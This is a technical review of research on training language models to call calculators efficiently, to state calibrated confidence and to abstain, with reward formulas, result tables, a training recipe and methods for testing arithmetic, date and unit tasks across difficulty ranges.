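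Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images, with tools for running code and searching. In their main comparison, tool use was 98% with an accuracy reward alone and 2% with both an accuracy reward and an efficiency reward. Accuracy was also higher with both rewards, for example rising from 51.0% to 54.1% on questions that require reasoning about charts. But raising the weight of the efficiency reward from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five sets of questions they compared.

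A single reward can work too, as Zeng and colleagues' penalty shows. They limited a model to 16 calls, so the penalty could never exceed 0.8 points, and a right answer always scored at least 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong one. Both designs ensure that a wrong answer earns nothing for making fewer calls, which seems to be what matters.

Both designs could still encourage lucky guesses. A model that multiplies two long numbers unaided and happens to be right earns more reward than one that gets the same answer with a calculator. The reward for accuracy discourages such guesses, since most of them fail. But near the competence boundary, where unaided answers are often right, avoiding the penalty for a call could outweigh the occasional error. For calculators, the penalty should be very small, because a call takes few resources and an error may do a lot of harm. A drop to 2% would be a bad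 result on Wu and colleagues' squares.

In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to call tools only when their confidence was low, using *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example replies. According to Sun and colleagues, this roughly halved the number of calls on arithmetic and question-answering tasks. The tools in that study returned the correct answer automatically, so a model couldn't fail by writing a bad expression, as it could with a real calculator.

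Sun and colleagues got much weaker results from the same kind of training. Their training examples were direct answers for tasks the model had solved without tools and full exchanges with a tool call for tasks it had failed.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Calls per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 88.2% | 120 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 900 examples | 91.0% | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 79.5% | 165 |
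| Llama 3.1 8B, 900 examples | 81.7% | 168 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 89.2% | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B, 900 examples | 91.3% | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B, 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 100 |

Here "untrained" means without this extra training. All the models became more accurate, but only the smallest one made clearly fewer calls. More examples didn't reduce how often Qwen3-4B made calls.

These results may differ from Zeng's and Yan's partly because imitation shows a model one good reply per task. Preference training and rewards compare several replies to the same task, so the model can learn that the one with fewer calls was better. Nobody has compared these methods on the same model and problems, though, and Sun and colleagues note that other forms of fine-tuning might work.

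All these training studies aimed mainly to reduce unnecessary calls. A developer who cares about silent errors also needs to know how often the trained model answers without calling a tool and gets it wrong. That rate can rise on the hardest inputs even while total calls fall and average accuracy improves.

### From noticing the need to checking the result

A model that calls a calculator at the right time still has to write the correct expression and, once the software has run it, copy the result and check that it makes sense. Small failure rates add up. If a model calls the calculator when it should 98% of the time, writes the right expression 95% of the time and copies the result correctly 99.5% of the time, it gets through all three steps only about 93% of the time.

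Medical calculators show what can go wrong. Doctors often use the Cockcroft–Gault formula to adjust doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. It estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of a waste product, creatinine, in millilitres per minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. Suppose a patient's notes describe a woman of 80 who weighs 132 pounds and has a creatinine level of 133 µmol/L. The model has to convert her weight to about 60 kg and her creatinine level to about 1.5 mg/dL. The correct result is 28.

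| What the model does | Result | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 28 | – |
| Leaves out the factor for women | 33 | Probably not |
| Enters 132 pounds as 132 kg | 62 | Probably not |
| Enters 133 µmol/L as 133 mg/dL | 0.3 | Yes, the value is far too low |
| Swaps two digits when copying | 82 | Only if they know the patient's kidneys are weak |

If a drug requires a lower dose when the result is below 30, a result of 33, 62 or 82 would lead to an overdose, even though the calculator works correctly in every row.

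Recognizing that a tool is needed is harder here than in a test of bare arithmetic. A doctor may ask only whether the usual dose is suitable, without mentioning a calculation. The question contains no long numbers, so a model or probe that relies on their length would not detect that a tool is needed. A rule requiring the calculator for every question about doses would avoid this problem.

Strong models' remaining errors probably come mainly from writing the expression. When forced to call the tool, GPT-5.5 got 100% of Wu and colleagues' products and squares right but only 75% of their word problems, where it had to work out what to calculate. Weaker models may fail to produce a usable request, as Llama 3.1 8B did in When2Tool.

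A developer can make this stage safer with a dedicated tool that contains the formula and takes age, sex, weight and creatinine as separate inputs, so the model can't leave out the factor for women. If the tool also takes units, it can convert them. It can reject a creatinine level of 133 mg/dL as impossible, but it has to accept a weight of 132 kg because some patients weigh that much.

Running the expression seldom causes trouble, but the type of calculator matters for long numbers. Many programs keep only about 16 significant digits. The square of a 22-digit number has 43 or 44 digits, so such a program would get most of them wrong without any warning. Python's whole numbers don't have this limit. A crash or an error message is less dangerous than a silent error, because the failure is visible to the model.

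Copying can be very reliable. The squares in Wu and colleagues' test had up to 80 digits, and four of the seven models scored 100% with the calculator, after rounding. But models do sometimes miscopy, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in long additions. A developer can remove this risk by having the software insert the result into the reply. Llama 3.2 3B got every square wrong, and we can't tell from Wu and colleagues' scores whether it wrote the wrong expression or failed to use the result.

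The final check is to compare the result with a rough estimate. For this patient, 60 × 60 ÷ 100 is 36, so 28 is plausible and 0.3 isn't. The estimate is too rough to catch the missing factor for women. It also won't catch the wrong weight if the model misread the notes, because it will use 132 kg in the estimate too.

The user can catch such an error if the reply includes the values the model entered. If the reply is "62 mL/min for a woman aged 80 who weighs 132 kg", a doctor who has seen the patient will know at once that the weight is wrong.

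## How can calibrated confidence and abstention be trained?

Developers often train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A model with a 5% chance of getting a long multiplication right then averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstention is never the best reply under this kind of scoring, however unsure the model is.

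Published tests often use the same scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, so teaching a model to abstain will usually lower its scores. The researchers propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points, which is the λ of the earlier scoring rule.

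Training results show the effect of this incentive. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on factual questions with the 1-or-0 reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions and got 44.5% wrong. Afterwards it never abstained and got 63% wrong, although its right answers also rose from 23% to 37%. Llama 3.1 8B's errors fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, but it had seldom abstained even before training. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built largely from unanswerable questions, also found that this stage of training made models worse at abstaining.

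### Learning from labelled examples

The earliest attempts to teach models about their limits trained them to imitate labeled examples. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples of arithmetic tasks such as addition, subtraction and rounding. They split the tasks by number of digits and format, had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each kind, and measured its accuracy. Each training example combined a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that kind of question. One example pairs the correct rounding of 57,368 to 57,400 with a confidence of 19%, because GPT-3 usually got such questions wrong. Since the labels depend only on the kind of question, they teach a model to recognize hard kinds but not to detect its own mistakes.

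Lin, Hilton and Evans then tested the model on questions unlike those in training. Some, such as naming a prime number below 208, had several right answers, and others involved multiplication or division. The table shows the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better.

| Source of the confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
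|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, without training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The trained confidence was clearly better on questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, it was no better than stating one fixed number and worse than the untrained token probabilities. The paper's conclusion that confidence generalized well to both sets is therefore too strong.

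In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a simpler label. They asked the model each training question once and compared its reply with the answer key. They fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if its reply had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. On a broad multiple-choice test, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with these labels and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Gains were often much smaller, and on unfamiliar subjects in another test, LLaMA-7B did worse with the labels (74.6 against 78.1).

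Labels based on a single attempt are unreliable near the limit of a model's competence. If a model gets half of all 20-digit sums right, it will learn to be sure about some and unsure about others purely by luck. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the least consistent answers as unsure, which generally worked better. This method needs no answer key, but it can mark a question as sure when the model is consistently wrong.

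### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can score the stated confidence directly, so the developer doesn't have to choose labels in advance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model finish each reply with an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of q from the usual reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

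p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, which gives it p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that states its true chance earns an average of 0.81 points for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. A model that states 95% for an answer with a 20% chance earns an average of 0.04 − 0.56, or −0.52.

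Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and score a perfect 0, while an honest answer with an 80% chance of being right would average −0.16. The type of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

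RLCR weakens the incentive to improve on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 points under the plain reward but only 0.0075 under RLCR. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.09 under RLCR.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The other experiment used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

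| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 1-or-0 reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

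RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate and hardly changed the number of right answers. On maths, however, a separate model trained to judge the answers had a higher AUROC, meaning its scores better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This approach requires a second large model, but the extra computation may be worthwhile when deciding which calculations to check.

RLCR training improves calibration more than telling a model to think about its uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and it wrote less than half as much text.

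Later work tries to improve how well confidence ranks answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised calibration stage before reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar questions, the supervised stage alone cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning improved both measures, on average, for all five methods tested. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares confidence across questions instead of scoring each answer separately. This let the model answer more questions than RLCR did at most of the error rates examined.

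With RLCR, a model states its confidence at the end of its reply, too late to help it decide whether to start a calculation. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. The first estimate could help the model decide whether to use a tool.

### Rewarding abstention

A developer can also directly train the decision to abstain. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, uses the earlier scoring rule as the training reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A reply in the wrong format also loses half of λ, so the model can't avoid the penalty by giving an unreadable answer.

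Mohamadi and colleagues first tested this on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who is who. They trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different λ, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven people. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest hard.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With a λ of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a λ of 20, it abstained on everything. With a λ of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but by step 300 it abstained on 10% of them and still on more than 95% of the hard ones.

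The trade-off was less favourable on MATH, the maths benchmark from the earlier table of penalties. With a λ of 10, the model abstained on about a third of the problems, and its accuracy on the problems it answered was 95.8%, compared with 88.6% without a penalty.

Some of those abstentions can be turned into correct answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one whenever the reply was "I don't know". This got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.58 replies per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote among 16 replies from the model trained without a penalty. But wrong answers rose to almost 10%, because the last model never abstains. Leaving it out lowered wrong answers to 6.9% and correct answers to 88.5%.

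### How training can lead to constant abstention

The puzzle model with a λ of 20 shows the main danger of rewarding abstention. At the start of training a model solves few problems, so abstaining is its best choice, but if it stops attempting problems, it no longer learns to solve them.

Gao and colleagues traced this process in models trained on factual questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those with above-average scores. Early on, many sets of replies contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstention scores above average in these sets, so training reinforces it. Once all the replies to a question are abstentions, their scores are equal and the model can learn nothing more from them.

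In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored right answers 1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Without training or an option to abstain, Granite 3.3 2B got 46.8% right and Qwen3-4B got 67.5%.

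| Reward for abstaining | Answer when p is above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The difference may depend on how each model's initial accuracy compared with the thresholds. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose above its initial accuracy, while Qwen, which started above all four thresholds, kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by up to 10 points, but Granite's jump is far larger than that.

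A threshold above the model's initial accuracy is a useful warning sign, though it doesn't always cause permanent collapse, as the puzzle model with a λ of 10 recovered. Arora and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training could work in a maze task with a safe exit if the reward for taking the exit stayed below the model's current success rate.

Reinforcement learning can also fail in the opposite way, by producing a model that never abstains. On open-ended maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain on 39% of problems by first fine-tuning it on medical questions, a random 30% of which had "I don't know" in place of the answer. With this extra stage, the model got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, compared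 with 66% right and 34% wrong without it. It therefore lost about four right answers for each error it avoided, though the two versions also had different rewards for abstaining, which may account for part of the gap.

### Two ways to prevent collapse

Gao and colleagues change the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one of its replies to a question is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, some questions use the plain 1-or-0 reward, which gives abstention no advantage over a wrong answer, so the model keeps trying to answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns the remaining errors into abstentions.

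The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions like those in training. The version of R-Tuning in this comparison replaced the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know".

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

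Training with KARL produced more right answers than training with the fixed rewards, but also more wrong ones. By the earlier scoring rule, KARL is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. Its advantage is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B. After training with the fixed rewards, that model abstained on 83% of the questions and got only 11.9% right, about half as many as before training.

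KARL counts a problem as solvable if at least one of eight attempts is right, which is too generous for calculations. A model that gets a product right 20% of the time will have at least one right answer in eight attempts 83% of the time. When it does, the reward for abstaining is the same as for a wrong answer, although the model would be wrong in four out of five attempts. A developer who needs 90% reliability would have to count a problem as solvable only if about 90% of the attempts succeeded.

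Arora and colleagues keep the scores fixed and change what training maximizes. A right answer earns 1, abstaining (or another safe fallback) earns c, and a wrong answer earns 0. A c of 0.8 is equivalent to a λ of 4. If P(right) and P(wrong) are the model's chances of each outcome on a problem, ordinary training maximizes P(right) + c × P(abstain). When a model abstains almost every time, the slope of this function is close to zero, so training barely changes the model. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

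(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of P(right) falls steeply as P(right) approaches zero, so a rare success has a large effect. Suppose 1 of 16 attempts is right, 11 are abstentions and 4 are wrong, with c at 0.4. The right answer then counts 19 times as much as an abstention under the new objective, compared with 2.5 times under the ordinary reward. The model still needs an occasional success, because if all 16 attempts are abstentions, there is again nothing to compare.

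The logarithmic objective can reward a model for sometimes answering when it should always abstain. With c at 0.8, a model that has a 50% chance of solving a problem scores best by always abstaining, but the objective is highest when the model answers 40% of the time, which leaves a 20% risk of a wrong answer. In general, when the model's chance of solving a problem is below c, the objective is highest at an error rate of 1 − c on that problem.

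The method worked well on maths. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using five values of c and a matching instruction for each. Ordinary training with c at 0.4 made the smaller model abstain on every training problem. With the new objective, it got 21% right and abstained on 58%. The sharp drop in AIME errors described earlier came from the larger model with the most cautious instruction.

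Arora and colleagues also compared their models with RLCR models that abstained whenever their stated confidence was below a cutoff. Across the range of cutoffs, their own models got more right answers at lower error rates. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their method scored better than an RLCR-style model whenever errors carried a penalty. Both teams were testing their own methods, and both measured only the decision to answer or abstain, not the probability that an RLCR model also gives the user.

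The two teams disagree about whether one model can work at several levels of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 among separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying penalties, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. Arora and colleagues used verbal instructions, a different objective and other models, so we can't tell which difference made their single model more responsive.

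### A recipe for a numerical task

No study has yet followed all these steps on arithmetic, dates or units, but each step addresses a problem that arose in the experiments above.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Choose the prompt, the reasoning budget and the tools that users will have, since the boundary depends on all of them.

2. **Sample inputs along the difficulty axis.** For addition, generate the same number of problems at every length from, say, 1 to 100 digits, and then add more where accuracy is falling. Vary the number of carries separately. For dates and units, deliberately include exceptions such as 2100 and squared units, because random sampling will rarely produce them. Keep some lengths and one whole operation out of training for later tests.

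3. **Measure unaided success repeatedly.** With 32 attempts at a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, the measured rate will usually be within 14 percentage points of the true one. Averaging over problems of the same length and number of carries gives a more precise estimate, but the groups must be narrow, or an easy problem will get a hard problem's label, as 57,368 did.

4. **Choose what the model should learn.** If users need a probability, use a reward like RLCR's. If the developer knows how much harm an error does, set λ and train abstention. If a calculator is available, the same measurements can show where to call it.

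5. **Teach the format with a few examples.** Show the model how to state a probability or say "I don't know", using the measured success rates to decide where. Keep abstentions to a minority of the examples. Jha and colleagues also tried labelling every question that Granite had failed, which made about 60% of the examples abstentions, and the results on maths were worse than with a random 30%. Check the model's other abilities too. Damani and colleagues gave a model 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty before RLCR training on maths. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

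6. **Start with a mild penalty.** Keep the threshold for answering below the model's current success rate at first, and raise it as the model improves. Record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each length. If right answers on short sums start to disappear, the model is collapsing into abstention. A gradual increase is not a guaranteed fix, since Arora and colleagues found that a reward tied to the current success rate could make a language model stop abstaining.

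7. **Measure again.** Suppose a model gets 60% of 30-digit sums right before training and 90% afterwards. With a threshold of 80%, it should have abstained on them before and should answer them now. If it learned from the old measurements, it will withhold answers that are usually right. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the boundary stops moving.

The last step matters most when the labels are fixed in advance. In the RLCR experiment on maths, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.7% during training, so success rates measured at the start would have been much too low by the end. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this because it scores new attempts at every step. A separate confidence model may also remain useful for a while as the main model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved one between different stages of a model's training and found an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 each time, but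 the benefit was less consistent for models from late in RLCR training.

### Does the behaviour transfer?

A model that learns to abstain on 60-digit sums may have learned something about its own reliability, or it may only have learned to say "I don't know" when it sees long numbers. Testing it on more sums of the same kind would not show which it had learned, but testing it on longer numbers, other operations, dates and units would.

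| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division | No better than one fixed confidence |
| Addition and subtraction | Questions with several right answers | Clearly better than one fixed confidence |
| HotpotQA, with RLCR | Six other sets of questions, two of them maths | Calibration error of 0.21, against 0.46 with the 1-or-0 reward |
| Maths, with RLCR | Five sets of questions on other subjects | Calibration error of 0.25, against 0.49 with the 1-or-0 reward |
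| Factual questions, with KARL | Biomedical questions | Wrong answers at 9.5%, against 43.9% with a prompt only |
| Maths, with Arora and colleagues' method | Mostly unanswerable questions | More abstention with more cautious instructions |
| Short numbers | Longer numbers | Not tested |
| Arithmetic | Dates or unit conversions | Not tested |

The results for RLCR are encouraging, but an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. Damani and colleagues also report only averages here, which could hide poor results on some subjects. Transfer can also fail badly. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 88% of a set of school science questions after training with the version of R-Tuning they tested, although it had answered 82% of them correctly with only a prompt.

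Transfer from maths to unanswerable questions is weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise the limits of its competence. A careful reader can often see that a question is missing information, but a long multiplication problem looks complete even if the model can't solve it.

Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether GPT-3 had learned a rule about long numbers by training a simple statistical model on the same examples, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the simple model's squared error was 17.7, compared with 12.7 for GPT-3. (The paper also gives 15.5 for GPT-3, which is still lower than 17.7, but doesn't explain the difference.) On questions with several right answers, the errors were almost equal, at 29.7 for the simple model and 29.0 for GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore seems to have used more than the length of the numbers,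 at least for multiplication and division. But the comparison favours GPT-3, because the simple model's training examples included no multiplication and so gave it no information that multiplication is harder than addition.

The puzzle results also leave open whether the model learned its own limits. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret its high abstention rate on hard puzzles as evidence that it did, but a model that abstained whenever a puzzle looked complicated would produce much the same pattern.

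*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a way to separate these explanations. It records the model's confidence in its answer to each question, then gives the model the option to abstain. A regression predicts abstention from this confidence and the question's difficulty, measured by average accuracy over repeated runs. For arithmetic, a researcher could instead measure difficulty by the number of digits and carries. If confidence no longer helped to predict abstention once the regression included these counts, the model would probably be following a rule about how problems look.

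Changing the reasoning budget would be a more direct test. A model that gets few 100-digit sums right when it answers immediately may get most of them right when it can write out the steps. With the larger budget, it should abstain less often if it has learned to track its own reliability, but just as often if it has learned only to abstain on 100-digit sums.

A rule about long numbers would also miss errors such as a forgotten leap-year exception or a skipped unit conversion. Until someone tests whether caution learned on sums carries over to dates and units, developers should train on every operation and kind of exception that matters.

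## How can the behaviour be verified across the whole range?

A model that signals its limits well on problems like those in its training may still fail to do so on longer numbers or rarer dates. To find out, a developer needs test inputs that cover the full range of each kind of difficulty, a program that computes the right answers, and separate results for each part of the range.

### Generating and recording the test

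| Task | What to vary | What to add on purpose | How to compute the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Number of digits, number of carries | Long runs of 9s, numbers with many zeros | Whole-number arithmetic with no length limit, as in Python |
| Dates | Days added, year, calendar | 29 February, the year 2100, nights when clocks change | A date library with a time-zone database |
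| Units | Number of conversions, rarity of the unit | Squared and cubed units, temperatures | A unit library that stores conversion factors as exact fractions |

Changing one property at a time makes it easier to tell why accuracy drops. The developer should test the model on each problem in the set-up that users will have, allow it to abstain, and ask how confident it is. If that set-up includes a tool, the developer should also run each problem without the tool and with the model required to call it, as Wu and colleagues did.

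For every attempt, the developer should save the full reply, the answer, the stated confidence, any abstention, and any tool call with its expression and result. The developer should also sort the failures. Atta-Duncan checks in a fixed order for a cut-off reply, a missing answer line, an unreadable number, an unknown unit, and a wrong value, which is the only one of these likely to be a silent error.

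### Mistakes in the answer key

Governments sometimes change their clock rules at short notice. Most of Mexico stopped changing its clocks in October 2022, so a checker with older time-zone data would mark correct times there as an hour off in the summer of 2023. The developer should record which version of the time-zone data the checker uses. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* uses only the rules for 2024 to 2026, which avoids guessing what the rules will be decades from now.

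An up-to-date library can still give wrong answers. If a Python program adds one minute to 1:59 am in New York on the night clocks go forward, the result by default is 2:00 am, which doesn't exist that night. The program has to convert the time to UTC, add the minute and convert it back to get 3:00 am. If a question uses a time that occurs twice when clocks go back, it must specify which occurrence, or the answer key must list both answers.

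Some units are ambiguous, so the question has to make clear which meaning is intended. A US gallon is about 3.79 litres and an imperial gallon about 4.55. A temperature of 10 °C is 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F.

Rounding causes similar trouble. Ten miles is exactly 16.09344 kilometres, so 16.1 and 16.09 are both reasonable answers unless the prompt sets the number of decimals. Exact halves need a rule too, because Python rounds 2.5 to 2 while many people learn to round it to 3. A checker that keeps the answer as an exact fraction until the final comparison adds no rounding errors of its own.

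Any of these mistakes can look like a failure of the model, so the developer should read a sample of the failures. Sato recommends checking the smallest problem that a model gets wrong, which quickly shows whether the model or the checker is at fault.

### Four measures for each slice

The table shows invented results for 1,000 sums at each of three lengths. A wrong answer counts as silent if it has no hedge and a stated confidence of at least 80%.

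| Length | Right | Silent errors | Wrong, with doubt | Abstained | Coverage | Error among answers | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 985 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 99.5% | 1.0% | −1 point |
| 30 digits | 780 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 90% | 13.3% | +3 points |
| 60 digits | 120 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 20% | 40% | +15 points |

The *silent-error rate* is the share of all inputs in the slice that get a silent error. It falls from 6% at 30 digits to 4% at 60 because the model abstains on most of the longer sums. But when it answers a 60-digit sum, it is wrong 40% of the time. A developer who looked only at this rate would conclude that the model handles 60 digits better than 30.

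The last column is a rough measure of calibration within each slice. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out within a slice, so the developer should also group answers into bands of similar confidence and calculate the calibration error from those. Each band needs enough answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model will show some calibration error by chance, and more of it when the bands contain few answers. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 20 answers right, its measured accuracy can easily be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

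### Building a curve of error against coverage

The results above depend on when the model abstains. To see how they would change if the model abstained more or less often, the developer can have it answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, then sort the answers from most to least confident. Accepting only the answers above a cutoff gives one point on the curve, and lowering the cutoff gives the rest.

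Suppose a model answers ten sums with confidences of 99%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and gets the ones at 85%, 60%, 50% and 40% wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 85% | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 60% | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

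If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the error would stay at about 40% at any coverage. If confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the error would be zero up to 60% coverage. When a model gives many answers the same confidence, a cutoff accepts or rejects all of them, so the curve has few usable points.

Each slice needs its own curve because a curve for all lengths combined, like a combined AUROC, can look good even if the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on long sums.

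The developer also has to test the chosen cutoff on new problems, since a cutoff that happened to suit the problems used to choose it will look better than it is. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) chooses its cutoffs on separate data for this reason, but notes that separate data alone doesn't guarantee the error rate in later use.

### What a test without errors can establish

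If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 100 trials without an error, the bound is about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if there are no errors, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two.

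The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. A hundred correct sums with random lengths from 1 to 100 digits include about one at each length, so they provide almost no evidence about 87-digit sums in particular. The trials must also be independent, because asking one question a hundred times tests only that question.

Testing many slices requires more trials per slice, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 20 slices, about one bound could be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all 20 are right, the developer can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. The bound then becomes about 6/n, so each slice needs twice as many trials for the same limit.

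### Random sampling, exhaustive testing and searching for the boundary

Random sampling is the best way to estimate how often users will get a wrong answer, if the sample resembles what they ask. But it can miss rare failures. If a model got exactly one of the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127 wrong, a random sample of 100 would include that product less than 1% of the time.

The average score on a random sample also depends on the range sampled. In Sato's tests, Qwen2.5-7B and the 72B version score almost equally well on products up to 20 × 20 or 50 × 50, but on products up to 99 × 99, the 7B model scores 93.2% and the 72B model 98.6%.

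Testing every input in a range finds every failure within it. Sato needed such exhaustive testing to establish GPT-5.2's zero-error horizon, but it is feasible only for small inputs because the number of cases grows so quickly. Multiplication of two ten-digit numbers alone has about 8 × 10^19 cases. The results also apply only to the one prompt and setting tested.

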